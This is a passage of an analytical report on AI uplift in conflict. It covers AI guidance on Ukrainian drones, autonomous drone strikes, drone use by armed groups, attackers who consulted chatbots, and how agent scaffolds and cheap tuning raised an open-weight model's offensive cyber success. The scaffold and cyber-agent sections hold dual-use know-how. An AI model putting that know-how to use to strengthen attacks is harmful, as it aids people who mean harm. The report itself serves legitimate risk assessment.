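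These rates come from interviews. Bondar writes that several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of the companies sell guidance systems, and the study doesn't include a trial comparing similar crews on similar missions with and without the software. The early users may also have been unusually skilled, because Bondar could confirm only 10,000 AI-guided drones among the nearly 2 million Ukraine ordered in 2024 (but thinks the real number may be much higher). Success means landing within a "reasonable radius", which is usually enough to hit a tank, but not necessarily where its armour is thin.

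CSIS summarises the gain as three- to fourfold, which matches only the upper end of the starting range. Reaching 70 to 80 per cent is a gain of 3.5 to 4 times from 20 per cent, but seven to eight times from 10 per cent. The same study puts highly skilled pilots at 30 to 50 per cent without guidance, so their gain would be 1.4 to 2.7 times, and the software probably helps poor pilots much more than good ones.

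Breaking Defense calculated that Ukraine could "easily" get a twelve-fold increase in killing power if half its drones had guidance in 2025, the share Bondar thought the military wanted. The calculation is wrong, because if half the drones hit four times as often and the rest don't change, the whole fleet hits 2.5 times as often. A twelve-fold increase would also require nearly five times as many drones.

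The makers' own figures for TFL-1 are similar. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones* reports that Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, claimed in September 2025 that it made strikes two to four times as effective and added 10 per cent to the cost. The company still gave those figures in December 2026 (Stanislavova, 2026, *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Merge*). DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* gives wider ranges, two to five times as effective for 10 to 20 per cent more. Azhnyuk also told the Kyiv Independent that, in preliminary results from one brigade, the hit rate had risen from 20 to 80 per cent.

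Some results come from the units using the modules. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* cites a Le Monde report that one unit hit its targets with all of its first ten launches and then ordered 30 more modules. The Nemesis brigade bought 100, and one of its pilots said roughly half of the first 20 strikes succeeded.

| Reported by | Without guidance | With guidance | Basis |
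|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews with soldiers and companies |
| Kyiv Independent | 20% | 80% | Maker's account of one brigade |
| Velhan | Not given | 10 of 10 | One unit's first launches |
| Velhan | Not given | About 10 of 20 | One pilot's account of combat in the Nemesis brigade |

The Nemesis result is the least favourable, and it comes from a customer in combat, so it deserves more weight than its size suggests. But it covers only 20 strikes, and ten hits in 20 is consistent with any true rate between about 27 and 73 per cent, which only just reaches the CSIS range. A gain of two or three times for an ordinary pilot looks well supported. A gain of four times or more is possible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from people with something to sell.

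The TFL-1 module costs $50 to $100, and a complete Vyriy-10, a widely used FPV drone, cost $448 with it built in when mass production began in September 2025. Sales are less well documented, and the figures here don't show how many guidance modules were delivered. About 20 brigades had the module in November 2025. Stanislavova reports that by December 2026 more than 70 military units were using the company's guidance, its products had shipped on drones from about 200 manufacturers, and demand exceeded what it could produce.

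### Cost per hit

A drone that hits 15 per cent of the time needs an average of about 6.7 launches per hit (1 ÷ 0.15). If each drone costs $500, each hit costs about $3,330. Suppose a $100 module raises the hit rate to 70 per cent. Each drone now costs $600, but a hit takes only about 1.4 launches and costs about $860, roughly a quarter as much.

More generally, let a drone cost *C* and hit with probability *p*, and let a module that costs *m* raise that probability to *q*. The cost per hit is *C*/*p* without the module and (*C* + *m*)/*q* with it. The module pays when the second number is smaller, which rearranges to:

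*q*/*p* > 1 + *m*/*C*

The module lowers the cost per hit only if it raises the hit rate by a larger factor than the cost of the drone. In the example the cost rises by a factor of 1.2, so the hit rate only has to rise from 15 to above 18 per cent. The doubts about the CSIS figures therefore hardly affect the case for buying the module. At the 50 per cent that the Nemesis pilot reported, a hit costs $1,200. If the same drone hit at 30 per cent, the low end of the maker's claim, a hit would cost $2,000.

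The condition is harder to meet when the drone already hits often. If the module raises the drone's cost by 20 per cent, it can't pay for itself once the unguided drone hits more than about 83 per cent of the time, because a hit rate can't exceed 100 per cent. Someone attacking an undefended target with no jammers nearby may gain little from terminal guidance.

Every launch also requires explosives and the pilot's time, with or without the module, so including them makes the extra $100 a smaller share of the total cost. Development costs make the module less economical, especially for small buyers. If retraining and testing the software costs *D* and the developer spreads this over *N* drones, each module costs *m* + *D*/*N*. With an invented development cost of $1 million, that adds $10 per drone for an army that buys 100,000 and $100,000 per drone for a group that wants ten. The group could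 afford the module only by getting the finished software from somebody else. Ukrainian firms try to prevent this by encrypting their software, and The Fourth Law has locked TFL-1 so that it won't work on Russian drones even if Russian forces capture it.

### Data and testing

The models were free, and the price of a module shows how little the electronics cost, so neither the model nor the chip was the scarce input. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that even Russian autonomous systems run on widely available single-board computers costing around $100.

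Suitable footage was much harder to get. Bondar told Breaking Defense that conditions differ so much along the front that developers often retrain a model for a single sector. The type of drone matters too, since a reconnaissance drone films the ground from high up and an FPV drone approaches its target near the ground. The camera also matters. Ukraine had collected more than 2 million hours of combat drone footage by late 2025, according to DroneXL, but Bondar says most of it came from cheap analogue cameras.

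The defence ministry's shared dataset improved the quality of training data as well as the quantity. The ministry's team set rules for labelling and held back some images from developers' training data, including tanks in bushes and under anti-drone nets, to measure how often a model was wrong. Companies train small models on the footage closest to what their own drones will film, and have to keep retraining these models because the enemy keeps changing its decoys and camouflage.

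The CSIS study, however, describes a Ukrainian company, ZIR, that trained its recognition software on open-source data and reports that it can lock onto vehicles and people from 1 kilometre away. If so, public images are enough to build a usable product, though it may not keep working when the season or the camouflage changes. ZIR still needs several weeks to a month to fit its system to each new type of drone, so testing and adjustment may be harder to avoid than the shortage of data.

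The slow start of terminal guidance supports the same conclusion. Breaking Defense reports that it was still unworkable on small, cheap drones in early 2024, although the models and chips were already on sale. Russia had put a similar feature on its Lancet attack drone and then apparently abandoned it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locks onto an armoured vehicle, swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. The Fourth Law spent nearly two years developing TFL-1.

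Russia also seems to need realistic tests. Kryzhanivska cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who argues that Russia sends jet-powered drones against Kyiv in daylight partly to calibrate their guidance, and learns from the videos that residents post. This is one analyst's interpretation, but it would explain why Russia flies these drones by day even though they are more effective at night.

Ukrainian terminal guidance combines publicly available models with an organised programme that can label footage on a large scale and test the results at the front.

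### Fibre-optic cable as the alternative

Comparing AI-guided drones only with radio-controlled ones overstates what the AI adds, because armies can also avoid jamming by controlling drones through fibre-optic cable. The Institute for the Study of War found that both sides had trouble with machine learning on drones in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to fibre-optic drones. Euromaidan Press (2025) quoted a Ukrainian soldier, Bohdan, whose unit had tried AI targeting and found it "still raw, unfinished tech" that did badly against vehicles on rough ground. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told the same outlet that fibre optics had proved far more effective.

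That was in September 2025, and the software has improved since, but cable has kept spreading. A year later, fibre-optic drones made up 70 per cent of those that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with Azhnyuk's forecast that most drones at the front would have guidance like TFL-1 by the middle of 2026. A drone can in principle have both, but one with a cable has much less need for software that takes over when the radio fails.

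Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with an AI system than with the other means available. At short range, where a drone can trail a fibre-optic cable, the uplift from terminal guidance may be modest, perhaps a lower price and a more agile drone. At long range it is probably larger. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Reuters, 2025) reports one pilot's claim that a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a tank would have been impossible without AI assistance. The fixed-wing drones that Axe describes operate up to about 150 miles behind the front, much too far to trail a cable.

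### How autonomous the drones are

In October 2025, developers of these systems were doubtful about going much further. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the guidance company Sine Engineering, told the Kyiv Independent that his firm was not pursuing full autonomy. He pointed out that Tesla had spent ten years and enormous sums on self-driving cars without making one that people could be sure of. Azhnyuk, who was more ambitious, thought one-off demonstrations were already feasible but mass deployment was still far off. Bondar expected AI to remain a supporting tool in the near future and suspected that marketing drove much of the talk. The article attributed the difficulty to hardware, because a small drone can't carry a powerful computer, yet it most needs to operate autonomously when it has lost all outside contact.

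Drones that choose their own targets had already killed people by then. The Swiss news site Watson (2026) reported that a Ukrainian unit had killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a truck with autonomous drones in a test two years earlier.

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators concluded that operators had sent it towards the station and left its software to pick the exact target on arrival, most likely the propane tanks. The drone did not reach the tanks. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), it failed to get round an apartment building, crashed into a wall and exploded near people sheltering there.

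The drone had no antenna, but that alone proves little, since a drone can fly to programmed coordinates with decades-old technology. Better evidence comes from its unencrypted computer, where Ukrainian experts say they could read the code that determined which kinds of object it would attack. All of this comes from the Ukrainian side. New York Times reporters saw the computers inside two other drones from the attacks on the city, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

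The strike weakens the argument that hardware is an obstacle. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model that Russia mass-produces, and its Nvidia minicomputer costs a few hundred dollars. Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that Nvidia doesn't sell the computer in Russia, but resellers supply it. Price may be more of an obstacle on a small FPV drone. Adding a $300 computer to a $500 drone makes it 1.6 times as expensive, so a hit rate of 15 per cent would have to rise above 24 per cent to justify the cost.

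Telling soldiers from civilians is still a problem, but it only restrains attackers who care about the difference. Ukraine was unwilling to let its long-range drones choose targets because they spend so long over Russian cities. According to the Ukrainian account, Russia trained its software on petrol pumps and propane tanks, which don't move or hide, and tested it in a city. An attacker willing to accept many mistakes can use autonomy long before it is reliable enough to satisfy Chulyk.

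Azhnyuk's doubt about mass deployment has proved more accurate. Ukrainian officials date Russia's tests with the Molniya to May 2026, and in August Meduza described both sides as still testing autonomous targeting. Ukraine is running tests in Crimea, with no reported deaths as of August. On 2 December, Russia attacked Kyiv with drones that used autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska writes that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator, but it is not clear whether the drones that attacked Kyiv chose their own targets.

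## Consumer drones and AI in the hands of armed groups and lone attackers

Armed groups elsewhere can buy the same parts as Ukraine's workshops, though few can afford millions of drones. In *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), the conflict-monitoring organisation ACLED counted 469 non-state groups that had attacked with drones at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025.

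States still carry out most drone attacks. According to an estimate in ASIS International's *Global Peacefulness Deteriorates*, the Russia-Ukraine war accounts for about four in five drone strikes recorded worldwide since 2018. The true share is probably higher if the estimate rests on data like ACLED's, which count all the strikes on one place in one day as a single event.

### The Islamic State's drone unit

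The Islamic State, a jihadist group that then ruled parts of Iraq and Syria, first killed with a drone in October 2016, when a bomb hidden inside a drone exploded as the two Kurdish soldiers who had brought it down were examining it. Within months the group was dropping small bombs from modified quadcopters. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) dates the peak to spring 2017, during the battle for Mosul, when the group carried out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month. An American general recalled a day when about 70 drones appeared and the Iraqi advance "nearly came to a screeching halt". By September, reported sightings had fallen to seven a month.

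Military officials believed that the bombings killed more than a dozen people. At the lower rate of 60 a month, there would have been 240 attacks in four months, so there were probably at least ten attacks for every death. The number of injuries is less certain. Rassler writes of dozens, but a surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that one hospital alone was receiving at least ten drone victims a day, which would exceed that total within a couple of weeks.

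An industry expert said a "sophisticated high schooler could put together" similar equipment, but the organisation behind it was much more complex. The Combating Terrorism Center (2017) at West Point, the US military academy, analysed 21 of the unit's documents from 2015, which a researcher had obtained in Mosul. The unit belonged to a brigade under a Committee of Military Manufacturing and Development. Seventeen of the documents were equipment lists, purchase requests or receipts. Two were four-page reports that pilots had filled in after training flights, with a box for the type of mission and space to record whether it had succeeded. Two of the six mission types on the form were attacks, so the group was planning armed drones about a year before it killed anyone with one.

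The group bought its drones and related parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Two Bangladeshi brothers made some of the purchases through firms they had set up in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. The group also held cities, which gave it factories and explosives.

With its purchasing network, workshops and standard forms, this unit counts as an organised programme under the definition used here. It is therefore evidence against the claim, although it did use consumer parts and people often cite it as the classic case of terrorists improvising with consumer technology.

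### Roadside bombs as a precedent

Improvised explosive devices are the older example of a cheap weapon made from ordinary parts, and they did far more harm than consumer drones have in the hands of armed groups and lone attackers. By most estimates, they caused roughly half of coalition combat deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan. They are probably the best precedent for the threat model if its claim is about total harm within a war.

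The supply networks looked much like ordinary trade. Rassler cites an investigation by Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons found in war zones. The investigation linked 50 companies in 20 countries to components of Islamic State bombs in Iraq and Syria. Buyers got most of the parts lawfully, often from small businesses in Iraq or Turkey that may not have known who their customers were. The insurgents who fought the coalition a decade earlier may have bought their parts differently.

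Conflict Armament Research also visited the Islamic State's weapons factories in Mosul and found a centrally controlled system in which each site reported its output and inspectors checked the products. The group made rockets and mortars this way, and Rassler thinks it ran its drone production similarly. Iraqi insurgents had a different advantage, because the fall of Saddam Hussein's army left large stocks of munitions unguarded. A few people in a country at peace would have neither the factories nor the munitions.

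### Myanmar

Myanmar comes closest to repeating Ukraine's volunteer period. After the army overthrew the elected government in February 2021, protesters with hardly any guns formed militias, and by December some were attacking with drones. They bought farm and camera drones from Chinese retailers and brought them over the border. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) counts more than 2,100 drone strike events by resistance groups, at over 600 locations, up to mid-2025. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Bata and Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid spread to commercial components, open-source knowledge, informal networks for sharing it, and improvised production, a list that comes close to defining improvised assembly.

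The drones had their largest effect after established armies adopted them. In late 2023, three ethnic armies in Myanmar with long experience of fighting the state launched an offensive called Operation 1027, after months of buying farm drones in bulk. Arnold (2026), in *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight*, reports that they probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs. By the end of 2024, resistance groups had taken more than 40 per cent of the country. Arnold also credits captured artillery and the exhaustion of government troops for these gains.

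The army then copied its opponents by buying 2,000 to 3,000 farm drones from China in mid-2024. It also created a Directorate of Drone Warfare and installed Chinese and Russian jammers at its bases. At the army's request, China restricted the flow of drones and parts to the rebels. The price of a farm drone rose from $3,000 in 2023 to about $6,250. One small group in the Sagaing region went back to fighting on the ground after jammers brought down seven of its drones.

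ACLED recorded more than 130 drone strike events by resistance groups in January 2024 and five or six by the army, according to DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare*. By February 2025 the army was ahead, with nearly 50. Its lead seems to have grown since then. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026) recorded 15 drone strike events in two weeks of February 2026 and attributed 13 to the army.

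The restrictions probably hurt Myanmar's rebels more than Ukraine, because the rebels had far less money for indirect purchases or home-made substitutes. But the jammers arrived at about the same time, and nobody has separated their effect from that of the restrictions. A source quoted by DW thought China had slowed the rebels' purchases without stopping them.

Even the rebels' successes took a lot of preparation. In November 2024, resistance groups attacked an airbase and an army base at Meiktila with 24 drones, damaging two aircraft and two weapons factories. They had planned the raid for nearly a year and lost a dozen drones in trials and in the attack.

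### The Sahel

*AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) analysed 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in Mali and six other African countries between September 2023 and July 2026. The al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM was responsible for more of them than any other group but had shown no new capability for over a year. The most advanced group was the Azawad Liberation Front, a Tuareg rebel movement in northern Mali with its own drone unit.

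On 11 March 2026 the Front used 18 pilots to fly about 25 drones against a military camp at Gao airport. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that this took 8,600 hours of training (nearly 480 per pilot), about 180 practice drones and a wider team of roughly 54 people. They modelled these figures from Ukrainian training data, adjusted for conditions in the Sahel, so the figures could be well off. A Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12 of the drones. Satellite images taken the next day showed no major damage.

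Lyammouri and Milnes judge that a shortage of drones limits these groups more than a lack of skill does. The groups have shown they can carry out each advanced tactic, but they do not do so in volume, which would require an industry or a state sponsor. This judgment agrees with the Ukrainian evidence.

Defenders used counter-drone equipment in only ten of the 245 cases, yet even the attacks that introduced a new capability often did minimal damage. This is some evidence against the idea that drones are much deadlier where nobody is jamming them. The most serious attack on a fixed site was the Islamic State's assault on an air base in Niamey, the capital of Niger, in January 2026. The fighters arrived on motorcycles and had mortars as well as drones, and sources disagree about whether the drones hit anything or only helped to find targets.

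### Mexico and Colombia

Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025*, counted drone attacks by cartels and other criminal groups in Mexico. According to Small Wars Journal's summary, *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026), they recorded 221 attacks, of which 27, or about one in eight, were fatal, and 77 deaths. A single campaign can greatly affect the totals, since one cartel carried out 15 of its 20 attacks of 2024 within 72 hours. The totals also vary between studies, and one covered in Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drones as Tools of Coercion* (2026) found only 44 incidents between 2017 and 2024.

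Cartels buy drones and parts through ordinary shops, but the largest user among them, the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, is well organised. Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drone Operations & Related Supply Chains* (2026) reports that police raids on the cartel have uncovered workshops for modifying drones, and the US National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) describes a trained group of operators within it. The NCTC knew of no cartel drone attack inside the United States, although drones launched from Mexico can reach across the border. It thought the cartels would probably avoid attacks that brought more attention from American police, so access to a weapon is a poor predictor of attacks by groups with a business to protect.

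The cartels have explosive weapons that kill more people per attack than drones do. Verza (2026), in *Mexican drug cartels are increasingly using bomb-laden drones and improvised explosive devices*, reports that one device in Michoacán killed eight soldiers in 2025, and that a bombing there that December killed five people. The average drone attack in the count by Doctor and colleagues killed about 0.35 people.

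Drone attacks are nevertheless increasing rapidly. KEYT reports that ACLED has counted around 670 armed-drone events in Latin America since 2018, more than 72 per cent of them since January 2025. In Colombia, ACLED recorded one attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to the Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The country's defence ministry counted 333 in 2025, more than twice ACLED's figure.

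| Group | Period | Recorded attacks | Average per month | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State, Iraq and Syria | Spring 2017 | No full count | 60 to over 100 | Drone unit with workshops and central purchasing |
| Myanmar resistance | December 2021 to mid-2025 | Over 2,100 | About 49 | From new local militias to long-standing ethnic armies |
| Sahel armed groups | September 2023 to July 2026 | 245 | About 7 | Insurgent groups, one with a declared drone unit |
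| Mexican cartels and gangs | 2021 to 2025 | 221 | About 4 | Criminal groups, one with trained operators |

The datasets define an attack differently, so only the large differences in the table are informative. The two highest rates belong to a group that governed cities and to a national uprising. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage (2025) argue in *On the Horizon* that advances from the war in Ukraine keep lowering the barriers to scale, speed and range for groups like these. The growth in Colombia supports their argument with respect to the number of attacks. Myanmar gives reason for caution about extrapolating on scale, because the rebels led for about three years and then lost the lead to a state with more money and better suppliers.

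Non-state actors have therefore adopted the Ukrainian prototype, but not at Ukrainian volume. The early Myanmar militias are the best example of improvised assembly here, but most of the other groups that used drones heavily had a standing organisation behind them. Few contributions from machine vision have been documented so far. The study behind the Mexican count predicts that AI-enabled autonomy will help cartels.

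### Lone attackers who consulted chatbots

Language models are components that supply advice instead of hardware. *Overlooking the obvious*, a September 2026 Breaking Defense article by Ryan Brobst of the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reports that the Islamic State has circulated a guide to AI tools and trains some supporters in person. Propaganda is the most common use, but members have also consulted AI about weapons. Brobst cites a study that found that the Nigerian group Boko Haram used AI to plan attacks.

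In January 2025, a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Law enforcement described it as the first known incident in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device. He shot himself and was the only person to die; seven others had minor injuries. He was a serving special forces soldier, so he probably needed less help than most people would. In February 2026, a school shooter in Canada allegedly consulted ChatGPT before a deadly attack.

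Neither case provides much evidence on whether a chatbot helps an attacker more than a search engine or a manual would. In the shooting, the weapon would have worked just as well without a chatbot, so the chatbot could only have contributed to the planning or to the decision to attack.

### How much of a large attack is knowledge

Brobst argues that AI companies have concentrated on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected the most likely danger, which is that AI will make attacks with guns and ordinary explosives more effective. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with these conventional weapons. This part of the argument is strong, because attackers who adopt a new tool will mostly use it for what they already do.

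Brobst also makes a more ambitious argument about the size of attacks, comparing the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 (5 killed) with the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 (168), and the San Bernardino shooting of 2015 (14) with the Paris attacks of the same year (130). Brobst attributes the differences in deaths largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, "all things which AI can assist with".

The second pair is easier to check. Two people attacked in San Bernardino and nine in Paris, killing an average of 7 people per attacker in San Bernardino and about 14 in Paris. The 9.3-fold difference in deaths is the product of 4.5 times as many attackers and about 2.1 times as many deaths per attacker. On a logarithmic scale, the number of attackers accounts for about two thirds of the gap. Better planning, heavier weapons and more crowded targets together account for the other third. This split is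 rough because planning also helped nine people act at once, but a chatbot cannot provide seven more attackers who are willing to die.

More people also make a plot easier to discover. If each participant had an independent 20 per cent chance of giving it away (an invented figure), a plot with two people would stay secret 64 per cent of the time (0.8²), and one with nine people only 13 per cent (0.8⁹). AI could replace an accomplice who only gives advice, which would help small cells stay small, but it helps much less with a plan that needs nine gunmen.

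In the first pair, the Oklahoma City and Boston bombings, two men were mainly responsible for each attack, so the number of attackers explains almost none of the difference in deaths. The Oklahoma City bomb weighed thousands of pounds, while the Boston bombs fitted into backpacks. Brobst concludes that "superior access to information led to a much deadlier result", but the deadlier attack came first, in 1995, and its bombers relied on military training, printed manuals and a novel. The Boston bombers had the internet and instructions from an al-Qaeda magazine, and killed far fewer people. Hands-on experience may have mattered. The ability to collect a very large quantity of material without being stopped also mattered, and advice alone does not get round restrictions on explosive materials.

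In Brobst's best example of a group that lacks knowledge, which is hypothetical, militants in Africa capture a Russian machine gun that none of them can operate and use AI to translate the manual. Captured weapons are common enough for this to matter. allAfrica's *West Africa* reports that Conflict Armament Research found that at least 20 per cent of the weapons used by jihadist groups in the Sahel came from national armies. But the group in the example already has fighters and has just won a battle.

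Four attacks, chosen because their death tolls differ so much, cannot give a general percentage. In these pairs, people and materials seem to account for more of the gap than information does. AI may make a larger difference to attacks that would otherwise fail, since Brobst names technical incompetence and poor logistics as major causes of failure. Suppose 20 of 100 plots succeed and kill three people each, for 60 deaths. If advice from AI doubled the success rate, 120 people would die, even though each successful attack would still kill three. A chatbot is better suited to giving such advice than a printed manual because it can answer follow-up questions, which especially helps someone working alone.

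Using a company's chatbot also creates evidence. Brobst wants the companies to work with police and intelligence agencies to find accounts used for illicit purposes, which could expose some plots before an attack. This would not detect someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

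## How an agent is built on an open-weight model

An open-weight model on its own can only generate text from text. It can't open a file, visit a website or send an email until somebody adds a scaffold, the software that turns its output into actions. People can download both for free, so combining them is among the closest software equivalents of improvised assembly. How much this matters depends on what the scaffold adds to a model that somebody else has already trained.

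### The loop

Suppose the treasurer of a tennis club wants to know which of its 300 members haven't paid this year's fee. The names are in a spreadsheet and the payments are in twelve monthly bank statements. The treasurer types the request, and the scaffold passes it to the model with a list of available tools for tasks such as reading a file or running a short program.

The model replies with text that proposes an action, such as opening the membership spreadsheet. The scaffold recognises this as a tool request, opens the file and adds its contents to the model's next input. The model might then propose opening the January statement, and the loop repeats. It ends when the model gives an answer instead of proposing an action, or when the agent reaches a limit on rounds or tokens (the fragments of words that models process).

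The model keeps nothing between rounds, so the scaffold must send it the history of the job each time. But a model can take in only so much text at once, and twelve bank statements may not fit. So the agent writes notes to a file, such as "January to March done, 71 payments matched", and the scaffold drops or shortens the older text. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes using a tool of this kind to keep long runs going. Notes can also preserve a mistake. If the agent skipped a page in March and recorded the month as done, it will probably never go back to that page.

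A larger scaffold can divide the work among sub-agents. The main agent might start four, give each three months of statements, and merge their lists at the end. Each sub-agent is a separate run of a model with its own instructions and an empty history, so it has plenty of room for its share of the statements. But if the main agent leaves out a detail, such as that one member pays from a spouse's account, the sub-agent has to work without it. The sub-agents can use the same model or different ones.

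Scaffolds differ in how much of this they include. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, uses a very simple one called ReAct, in which the agent acts, sees the result and repeats. It also uses a more elaborate one called Triframe, in which one sub-agent suggests a strategy before each action, several others propose actions, and another group rates the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated proposal. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is close to ReAct's simple loop. Anthropic's Claude Code is also a simple loop, but it can start sub-agents to search through code or plan the next steps.

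### How errors build up

Suppose a job takes *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, the errors are independent, and a single error spoils the result. The job succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A 50-step job succeeds about 36 per cent of the time if the agent is 98 per cent reliable at each step, and about 78 per cent of the time if it is 99.5 per cent reliable.

A difference of 1.5 percentage points, which would hardly show in a test of single steps, therefore more than doubles the success rate on the long job. It has an even larger effect on how long a job an agent can manage. An agent that is 98 per cent reliable at each step has an even chance of finishing a job of about 34 steps, while one that is 99.5 per cent reliable has the same chance of finishing about 138. Cutting the error rate to a quarter makes the feasible job about four times as long, so a modest improvement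 in a model can look like a sudden new ability to do long tasks.

### Checking and retrying

The formula is often too pessimistic because it doesn't account for anyone noticing an error. In the treasurer's job, for example, the payments the agent lists for each month should add up to the total on the statement. If they don't, the agent can redo that month.

Let the check catch a share *c* of the errors and never reject correct work, and let the agent retry a failed step once. Each step then succeeds with probability *p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *p*. For an agent with 98 per cent reliability, this gives:

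| Share of errors caught | Success per step | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 36% |
| Half | 98.98% | 60% |
| Nine in ten | 99.76% | 89% |
| All | 99.96% | 98% |

A check that catches nine in ten errors helps more here than a better model that makes a quarter as many errors, because that model would reach only 78 per cent.

These figures hold only if each retry is independent of earlier attempts, but a model that misreads a name once may well misread it again. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that agents working on computer security puzzles often got stuck repeating one command. Giving such agents more rounds brought smaller and smaller gains.

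An agent can also repeat the whole job. If one attempt succeeds 36 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is about 90 per cent. Repetition only helps if somebody can tell which attempt was right and the failures do no lasting damage. The treasurer can run the comparison five times on the same files, but can't take back 300 reminders sent to the wrong people.

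Wei and colleagues make the same distinction in computer security. Someone studying a copy of a program on their own machine can retry as often as they like, while a login page that locks accounts after several failures allows very few attempts. They argue that security is otherwise unusually well suited to retrying, because an attacker can usually see at once whether an attempt has worked. Agents can therefore easily check their work in a field where they could do serious harm.

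AISI's *More compute, more capability* supports this with tests in several fields. The institute gave agents larger and larger token budgets, which they could spend on one long attempt or several shorter ones. Gains seemed strongest in programming, security and mathematics, where an agent can check its work. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. In security, when the limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the longest tasks the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time went from about 2 hours of skilled human work to about 14.

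Budgets of this size are affordable. In AISI's joint study with the security company Irregular, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI around $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular recommends judging agents by cost per success, the equivalent of a drone's cost per hit. This cost falls at first as the budget grows, because very short runs rarely succeed. AISI expects it to rise again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain costs more than the last.

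Retrying does not help with a step that a model can never do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a simulated company network where an agent must complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, kept pace with a leading closed model up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether stalls like this come from a single step that is too hard or from trouble following a long plan. Better checking and note-taking might solve the planning problem, but they probably would not get a model past a step that is too hard.

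### Measuring what the scaffold adds

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common unit for improvements made to a model after training. The unit, compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) would have to grow to give the same improvement. If a model with a scaffold scores as well as a model of the same kind trained with five times the compute but no scaffold, the gain is 5.

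Most of the published techniques measured this way, which included tools, prompts and scaffolds, had gains above 5. An agent scaffold had a gain of more than 10 on a test of short programming problems, but made the model about 80 times as expensive to run. A program that rated 100 candidate answers and submitted the best one had a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics test, at about 200 times the running cost.

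A company with millions of users could hardly accept running costs 80 times as high, but someone who needs a single success might not notice them. Some of the techniques also required retraining the model, which typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, and 0.01 per cent of that is $5,000. They conclude that far more people could improve advanced models in this way than could train them.

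The researchers who made these estimates ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. A gain on one test is also weak evidence of gains on other tasks, since ten times the training compute improves a model at almost everything, while a scaffold for programming mostly improves programming. The estimates are now useful mainly as history, because developers have since trained their models to work as agents, and the models already have some of the abilities that a scaffold added in 2023.

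### A cyber agent improved for $36

Wei and colleagues tested how far somebody with very little money could improve an agent built from public parts. They combined Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight programming model, with a scaffold published by other researchers. They tested the agent on 36 puzzles from a security competition for high school students. To solve a puzzle, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. Before any improvements, the agent solved 58 per cent of the puzzles on average in a single attempt.

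Wei and colleagues set a budget of eight hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor that would have cost less than $36 to rent for that time. They allowed no help from people or stronger models. They compared repeated attempts, more rounds per attempt, instructions that the model revised after each failure, retraining on the agent's own successes, and automatic changes to the scaffold's workflow. The best result was more than 40 per cent above the baseline. The agent solved at least 81 per cent of the puzzles, or about 29 of the 36 puzzles, up from 21.

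Revising the instructions helped most, and it worked better than simply trying again. Retraining on only 33 successful runs improved results on new puzzles, but it also made the agent's attempts more alike, so repeating them helped less. Retraining and workflow changes also used much of the budget before the agent attempted any test puzzles.

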